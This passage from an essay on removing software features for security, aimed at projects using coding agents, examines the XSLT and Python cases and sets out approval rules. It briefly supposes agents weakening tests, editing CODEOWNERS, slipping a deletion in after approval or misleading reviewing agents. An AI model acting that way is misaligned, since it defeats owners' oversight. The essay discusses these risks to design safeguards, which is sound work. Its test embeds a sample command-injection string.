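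A deletion also leaves nothing in the code for a later agent to find. Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, proposes recording decisions in commit messages, with fields for rejected alternatives, reversibility and instructions to whoever changes the code next. Stetsenko argues that comments go out of date, while a commit message stays attached to the change it describes, and outlines a trial but reports no results. The message helps only if the agent searches the history, and an agent asked to add PDF export may not.

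A test is harder to overlook, because it fails when somebody brings the flaw back:

```python
# Version 4.1 removed PDF export because make-pdf
# runs commands hidden in report text.
# A new exporter is fine if it passes this test.
def test_report_text_cannot_run_commands(tmp_path):
    marker = tmp_path / "attacked"
    report = make_report("{{run touch " + str(marker) + "}}")
    for export in all_exporters():
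        export(report, "test.pdf")
    assert not marker.exists()
```

The report contains a hidden command that creates a file called `attacked`. With no exporters left, the test passes. If an agent restores the old function to the list of exporters, the file appears and the test fails. A safe replacement would pass. The team should run the test on version 4.0.2 first to make sure it fails there.

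The comment gives a reason because an unexplained ban on `make-pdf` wouldn't stop an agent from choosing another program with the same flaw. Zarzycki found that 74.0% of the directives projects write for agents give no reason. A project that relies on a test like this one should also forbid agents to skip, weaken or delete tests. Only 4.9% of the files with rules about writing tests include such a ban.

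### Telling users without helping attackers

The model entry would also be useful to an attacker. If the agent posts it in a public pull request on 6 May and the update comes out on 14 May, attackers have eight days to use it while every installation is still vulnerable. The agent should therefore prepare the change and the full record in private. GitHub lets maintainers do this in a temporary private copy of the project, linked to a draft advisory.

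Many people remain at risk after the release because they take weeks to update. Leaving out the details gives them limited protection, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program, and an attacker who notices a deleted call to `make-pdf` knows where to look. It also leaves administrators uninformed. One who reads only "various improvements" has no reason to hurry, and one whose server may already have been attacked won't know what to search for in the logs.

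A sensible compromise is to publish in two stages. On release day, users should learn what no longer works, which versions are vulnerable, how serious the danger is and what to do until they can update. The owner can hold back the format of the hidden command and the test, which contains a working attack, until more people have updated. It's best to set the second date in advance so that it isn't forgotten. In 2021 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a similar schedule. Developers normally had 90 days to fix a flaw, and if they met the deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing technical details.

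Until the second date, the public code can include a comment with a request for developers to contact the security team before restoring export. The test can run in a private repository.

If attackers are already using the flaw, as they were with Log4j, secrecy mostly hides it from defenders. The owner should publish a warning at once, even if no update is ready, and explain how to switch export off. If the owner runs every copy of the software, as with many web services, it can update them all first and publish the details the same day.

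The reviewer and the person approving the removal need the full entry from the start. They can't judge whether the danger justifies losing export if the agent has hidden the danger from them as well.

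## Who may authorise a removal?

A removal needs approval from somebody entitled to give it, but authority alone doesn't make for a good decision. Three roles are involved:

- Somebody judges the danger. For the export function, this could be a security engineer who can tell whether the attack works and what it would expose.
- Somebody knows the users. Support staff may know that accountants export reports on the last day of every month, which nobody could learn from the code.
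- Somebody decides. This is the owner, who has to answer for the result.

In a one-person project, the same developer does all three. In a larger one, each person has only some of the relevant information. Security engineers rarely hear from people who like a feature, and support staff never hear about the break-ins that removing it prevented. The Linux maintainers were entitled to delete old network drivers, but they overlooked a message from somebody who was using one.

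A coding agent can do much of the work in the first two roles, such as trying the attack and counting last month's exports, but it can't give itself the authority to decide, however good its analysis is.

### Why the agent shouldn't approve its own proposal

An agent that proposes a removal has already concluded that the danger is real and that no repair would be enough. If it misread the code the first time, it will probably misread it again when it checks. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten in every hundred proposed removals are mistakes. If a reviewer who starts afresh catches seven of them and the agent reviewing its own proposals catches only one, self-review lets nine mistakes through instead of three.

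Review by a second agent helps only if that agent is likely to make different mistakes from the first. The official fix misled 1Password's AI graders, and the first agent's explanation could mislead a reviewing agent in the same way. It is better to give the reviewing agent the original request and both versions of the code, and to treat its opinion as advice to the owner.

People who lose a feature also need somebody who can hear their objection and reverse the decision. Rozycki could get the 3c509 driver back because there were maintainers to write to. An agent won't be available to answer an accountant who emails a month after its run has ended.

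The person who gave the agent its task isn't a neutral judge either, especially if they have a deadline to clear an alert. When GitHub launched its coding agent in May 2025, it announced that the developer who asked for a pull request could not approve it. That is a sensible rule for removals, at least in projects with more than one developer.

### Google's case against XSLT

XSLT is a language for turning XML, a format for structured data, into web pages. A blog can publish its latest posts as an XML file with an XSLT stylesheet attached, and the browser turns the file into a readable page. Scripts on a page can also call the browser's XSLT processor directly. In November 2026 Google disabled both uses in its browser, Chrome.

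Mason Freed, a Google engineer, made the request for approval. *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Freed, 2025) explained that browsers still used the 1999 version of XSLT, and that Chrome ran it with an ageing library called libxslt. The library is written in C, a language in which programmers easily make memory errors that let attackers run their own code. Nobody maintained it for about six months of 2025, and several recent attacks on browsers had used XSLT. Any website could send a browser an XSLT file, so even people who had never needed one were at risk.

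Meyer (2025) reports in *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT* that somebody at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, raised the idea of removing XSLT in a regular call between browser makers. Freed then opened a public discussion on 1 August 2025. Developers of Firefox and of WebKit, the engine behind Safari, mostly gave tentative support. Many web developers objected, and the discussion looked to them as if it was for show, because within two weeks Google had also proposed deleting XSLT from the web standard. Meyer replied that proposing the code changes only makes clear what a removal would involve, but concluded that anyone who proposes a removal in public should link to the decision process and say what stage it has reached. This seems right, because outsiders who can't tell whether a removal is still under discussion will assume it has already been decided.

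Chrome counts how often pages use each feature. Freed reported that scripts called the XSLT processor in about 0.05% of page loads on average, and that XML files with XSLT stylesheets accounted for about 0.001%. Five days later, Chrome for Developers' *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser* gave about 0.02% for all uses. Chrome's developers normally want usage to be below 0.001% before removing a feature, so XSLT was at about 20 to 50 times the usual limit. Freed acknowledged this and argued that the risk to every Chrome user outweighed it. Under Google's general policy, described in Chrome for Developers' *Feature deprecation and removal in Chrome*, a severe security risk can justify such a removal, though Google usually keeps a feature that other browsers plan to go on supporting.

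Freed also checked how sites that used XSLT fared without it, and about 75% showed no visible damage. Freed had written a polyfill, a script that supplies a feature the browser lacks, and it repaired 82% of the rest. A site's owner could usually add it with a single line. Out of 1,000 sites that used XSLT, about 750 would be fine, 205 would need the polyfill, and 45 would stay broken even with it. If no site owner did anything, the other 250 would all break for any visitor who hadn't installed a browser extension containing the same polyfill.

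Freed needed approval for the plan from Chrome's API owners, a group that approves changes to what web pages can do. On 29 October, Vladimir Levin approved it with conditions, and Chris Harrelson agreed to the same steps. Freed had intended to switch XSLT off in test versions of Chrome in March 2026. Levin wanted this done as soon as possible, "to find real breakages that we may be missing", and asked for a report after three months. Freed agreed to both.

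### Thirteen months' notice

The plan had these main dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Chrome starts showing early warnings to developers |
| 2 December 2025 | Google officially declares XSLT obsolete, with stronger warnings |
| 25 August 2026 | Sites and organisations can start testing the temporary exceptions |
| 17 November 2026 | XSLT stops working for everyone without an exception |
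| 17 August 2027 | The exceptions end |

A site could get an exception by joining an "origin trial", which keeps a feature working on that site, and an organisation could get one by setting a policy on the computers it manages. Google moved the switch-off from Chrome 155 to Chrome 158 without changing the date, probably because Chrome began to release new versions every two weeks. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* list that change next to the removal of XSLT.

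Other browser makers set their own terms. Microsoft builds Edge from the same code as Chrome but tells site developers that it may defer changes. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) called XSLT a "disproportionate attack surface" and encouraged organisations to test their systems without it. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Edge Retires Native XSLT* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to switch it off by default in December, a month after Google, and to end the override in summer 2027. Firefox has had a similar policy setting since version 151, according to Mozilla's *XSLTEnabled*.

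### A router nobody can update

*Request to retain XSLT support due to telecom CPE architecture* (Kharichev, 2026), submitted by a telecom supplier in March, was the most detailed objection. Kharichev wrote that the company's systems and many of its customers' routers send out XML. Other machines read it directly, and browsers use XSLT to turn it into control screens for people. The design had been in use since 2011, and many of the routers couldn't be updated or replaced. Kharichev asked browser makers to keep XSLT at least behind a policy setting, or to offer a long-term compatibility mode or a safer XSLT engine.

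Freed replied the same day that machines could still read the XML, because only the conversion into web pages was going away. The company could load the polyfill by adding one line to its XML, or people could install the extension in their browsers if the XML couldn't be edited. If nobody could update the browser either, that browser would keep XSLT.

Kharichev replied that replacing XSLT would mean building a second interface, with a lot of new code and new security risks. Freed asked why the one-line polyfill wouldn't work, and the two continued by email. Freed's suggestions would probably work inside a company that manages its own computers. They are less convincing for a household with an old router, where somebody would have to work out why the settings page had stopped working and then find the right extension.

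Other people asked why Google didn't build the polyfill into Chrome. The polyfill runs as WebAssembly, a form of code that browsers confine so that a memory error does much less harm. Building it in would apparently have removed most of the danger without breaking any pages. This is the strongest objection because it offers a milder alternative to removal. Harrelson replied only that, "for lots of technical reasons", building it in and maintaining it would be much harder than it might seem. That may well be true, but people outside the team couldn't check it. A one-sentence dismissal of a repair warrants a follow-up question, whether it comes from Google or a coding agent.

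### What broke

Some damage came before the switch-off. Thomson Reuters, which sells the document store GoFileRoom to accounting firms, warned that Chrome 146 would leave several screens blank from 10 March 2026 and told customers to turn off Chrome's automatic updates. Its *Google Chrome v146 compatibility issue with GoFileRoom* now opens with a correction saying that only test versions had changed and that customers don't need to disable updates. Any customer who followed the original advice stopped receiving fixes for every other flaw in Chrome.

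The makers of K2, a tool for business forms and workflows, issued updates that no longer need XSLT in the browser. *XSLT Deprecation in Google Chrome Browser* (CodiKaji, 2026) also lists freezing the browser's version for three to six months as a fallback, with a warning about the security risk. Chrome 158 alone contained 204 security fixes, so a customer who froze an earlier version to keep XSLT would have made a bad trade by missing them.

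Google switched XSLT off on 17 November as planned. A few days later, Newswire's *Chrome 158 drops XSLT, New Zealand sitemaps show raw code* (2026), an article written by AI, reported a check of sitemaps from 50 well-known New Zealand websites. Sitemaps are XML files that list a site's pages for search engines. Of the 36 that could be read, nine relied on XSLT and now appeared in Chrome as raw code. The damage was cosmetic, since search engines read the XML itself. Taylor's *Your WordPress Sitemap Isn't Broken* (2026) warned site owners against unnecessary repairs.

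A quarter of those sitemaps used a feature that appears in about one page load in 5,000. Both figures can be right, because people hardly ever open a sitemap. An owner who wants to know how much harm a removal will do should therefore consider how many people rely on the feature as well as how often they use it. A company might export its tax report only once a year and still depend on the export button.

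Thirteen months was not long enough for everyone. Yoast, which makes a popular add-on for the publishing system WordPress, removed its XSLT stylesheet on 18 November, one day after the switch-off. WordPress planned to do the same on 8 December. The contributor pbiron had asked for a replacement in *provide an alternative to the XSLT stylesheet processing instruction for XML Sitemaps*, while another contributor, masteradhoc, proposed in *Sitemaps* to delete what would become "dead weight". WordPress chose deletion, so sitemaps lost their readable view.

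Microsoft was also late. Windows Forum's *KB5130994* (2026) reported in October that Remote Desktop Web Access, which employees use to open office programs in a browser, could fail without XSLT. Six months after urging its customers to test their own systems, Microsoft offered three workarounds but hadn't finished a fix.

More serious failures are possible in software that organisations haven't updated. Mosaic is a case-management system for social care. Willson predicted in *Browser changes affecting Mosaic forms* that in versions before 26.1, every form would go blank and users wouldn't be able to reach the data in it. Organisations can use the policy setting to prevent this until August 2027, so the worst damage may come when the exceptions end.

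### Was there "no practical loss"?

Google promised "no practical loss of capability for developers" on its developer page. This is mostly true for a developer who can edit the site and is willing to run a script, because XSLT still works on servers and the polyfill repairs most damaged pages.

By Freed's own estimate, though, 18% of the visibly damaged sites couldn't use the polyfill, mainly because browsers restrict which files from other sites a script may read. Pfefferle (2026) pointed out in *Wer sieht schon gerne XML?* that XSLT had made a blog's feed readable without JavaScript and without installing anything on the server. The polyfill is itself JavaScript, so a feed that relies on it is no longer readable without JavaScript. Routers that can't be updated and old pages that nobody maintains can't load the polyfill either.

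The promise also mentions only developers. A person who opens an abandoned page and sees raw code has lost something, even if a developer could have prevented it. It would have been more accurate to call this "a small loss, which we think is worth the added security", and Freed came close to saying that in the request for approval.

The removal was probably justified. It addressed a real danger to a very large number of people, the right group approved it, and those affected got more than a year's notice. The justification is weakest on whether a milder alternative was possible, because Google never explained publicly in any detail why it couldn't build in its own polyfill.

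### Python's limit on long numbers

In September 2022 Python's developers gave no notice. Python could convert a number of any length between decimal digits and its internal form, but doubling the number of digits quadrupled the time this took. Converting a number with 500,000 digits could take a fast processor more than a second. An attacker could make a web service stop responding by sending it many such numbers. This flaw is known as CVE-2020-10735.

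The fix stopped Python, by default, from converting numbers of more than 4,300 digits. It arrived in routine maintenance releases, which people install because they expect nothing to break.

Few programs handle numbers that long, but mathematical ones do. Oscar Benjamin, a developer of the algebra library SymPy, objected on Python's public forum that the releases had broken working code. Programmers could raise the limit or turn it off, but the setting applied to the whole running program. A library couldn't lift the limit for its own calculations without also lifting it for a web service that used the library.

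Critics also objected to how the developers made the decision. The record's number dates from 2020, so about two years had passed, yet the developers worked out the fix in private as if it were an emergency. Privacy is useful when a public discussion would tell attackers something new, but anybody could discover this problem by timing a few conversions. Secrecy therefore protected little, and it excluded the people who could have predicted what would break from the discussion.

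Python's limit is easier to defend than the way it was adopted. It protects servers without any action from their owners, and mathematicians can turn it off with one setting that doesn't expire, whereas XSLT's exceptions end after nine months. But Google gave thirteen months' notice of a removal that addressed attacks on people's computers, while Python gave its users no notice of a limit that addressed a flaw that could make a server stop responding. Python had people to judge the danger and people entitled to decide, but it also needed to hear from somebody who worked with very long numbers. A week of public discussion might have been enough.

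### Two written rules on breaking things for security

Under Python's compatibility policy, PEP 387, developers normally have to show a warning for at least two yearly releases before removing a feature. The Steering Council, five people elected by Python's core developers, can grant exceptions in "extreme situations", such as when a feature is dangerously broken or insecure, or when nobody could reasonably be relying on it.

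Go's developers promise that programs written for version 1 of the language, which comes from Google, will keep working with later versions. As one exception, they "reserve the right" to break compatibility if a security problem requires it. They don't state in the promise how dangerous a problem must be or who decides.

PEP 387 is the better model for authorising a removal, because anyone can see whose approval is required and that the standard for approval is high. However, it doesn't fully separate the people who write a change from those who approve it. Gregory Smith, who helped write the integer limit, was also on the Steering Council that year. This overlap matters less on a council of five than it would if Smith had been deciding alone.

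Go's developers do more to help people after a change. In 2022, they stopped Go programs from accidentally running a file in the current folder when they meant to run an installed tool. An attacker could have exploited this by putting a malicious `git.exe` in a folder that somebody would download. Programs that relied on the old behaviour could restore it with a setting. Since 2023, the developers have normally provided such settings for changes that may break programs, and they keep each setting for at least two years.

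A project that uses coding agents could name who may approve a removal and require that removals be reversible for a set period. "Only Ana Ruiz may approve a removal, and each one must be reversible for at least six months" is much harder to misread than "agents may break compatibility for security reasons", which is too loose because an agent can describe almost any deletion as a security measure.

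### Is human approval too slow, or just a formality?

Requiring approval can cause delay, because an agent can write a patch in minutes and then wait days for a person. In the XSLT case, approval took five days and the rest of the process took almost thirteen months, most of which went to warnings, tests and updates to other people's software. That work would have been necessary whoever approved the plan. The wait can be a larger share of the delay in a small project, but a repair such as diff A doesn't need to wait for approval, and an emergency calls for a different procedure.

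A more serious objection is that busy people approve most of what agents put in front of them, so the approval may mean nothing. An approval that nobody thought about can be worse than none, because others will assume that somebody checked. Chrome's API owners accepted the removal within days, but they considered the plan carefully enough to change it so that real failures would show up sooner.

An owner can check whether approvals are a formality by looking at how often approvers reject or change a proposed removal. If they have accepted the last 200 without comment, either the agent's proposals are unusually good or nobody is reading them. The owner can also occasionally submit a proposal that should be rejected, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails. If approvers accept it, requiring more approvals won't help. It would make more sense to send them fewer requests, ask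 them to state in their own words what users will lose, or stop the agent from proposing removals for a while.

### Settings for a project with agents

On GitHub, a project can list the people responsible for each part of the code in a file called `CODEOWNERS`. For the reporting tool, it might contain:

```
/src/export/           @ana-ruiz
/tests/                @ana-ruiz
/.github/CODEOWNERS    @ana-ruiz
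```

The project can then block any change to these files until a listed person approves it. Without the last line, an agent could edit the list without approval. If a line names two people, approval from either is enough, so adding someone from support doesn't guarantee that support will review the change. The project should also cancel an approval if the code changes afterwards. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a repair and then add a deletion. The agent's account shouldn't be able to approve changes or bypass these rules.

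`CODEOWNERS` assigns reviewers by file path, so Ruiz will see every change to the export folder, including spelling corrections, but not a change elsewhere that turns export off by default. A deletion check can fill part of this gap if it covers functions and defaults as well as deleted files. When it finds a loss of functionality, it should block the merge until the owner has approved that particular loss.

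Many coding agents can be set to ask before running certain commands, such as `rm`, which deletes files. This is worth doing to protect data, which may be impossible to recover. It is better to approve the removal of a feature at the merge, when reviewers can inspect the whole change regardless of how the agent made it.

Removals should go in pull requests of their own, with the removal record as the description. This makes them easy to refuse and to count, and a sudden rise in their number is worth investigating.

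### Emergencies

If attackers are using a feature at two in the morning, the owner's approval may come too late. The owner can avoid this delay by giving permission in advance, as long as it covers only switching features off. Both the engineer on duty and an agent can be given this permission.

Each emergency switch-off should have a named reviewer and a deadline for the review. For the reporting tool, the engineer on duty might have an hour to confirm that the attack is real, and Ruiz until noon on the next working day to decide whether to restore export, repair it or keep it off.

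The rules also have to cover what happens if Ruiz misses the deadline. The feature should stay off, with a second authorised person alerted and the next release blocked until that person or Ruiz decides. Restoring the feature automatically could let the attackers back in, while leaving it off indefinitely would turn a temporary measure into a removal that nobody approved.

The reviewer should also ask whether the emergency was real. If an agent uses the emergency route every week, it probably needs stricter rules of evidence.

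### How much approval is enough?

The right level of approval depends mainly on how many people a removal reaches and how easily the owner can undo it:

| Who it reaches | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet (unreleased code) | The developer in charge of the branch | The owner |
| One team | The owner | The owner, after asking the team |
| Known customers | The owner, after asking support staff | The owner and a security reviewer, after notifying customers |
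| Unknown users | The owner, after a public notice | Several owners, after a public notice and a trial in test versions |

The owner can delegate the easier cases to somebody else, but not to the agent that proposes the removal. If nobody knows who uses a feature, the last row applies, even if the software seems obscure.

Removing XSLT belongs in the bottom right corner of the table, and Google roughly followed the table. Debian's change to OpenSSL also belongs there because it left weak keys behind, and one developer's reply on a mailing list wasn't enough to authorise it. Python's integer limit was easy to undo but affected unknown users, so its developers should have given public notice first.
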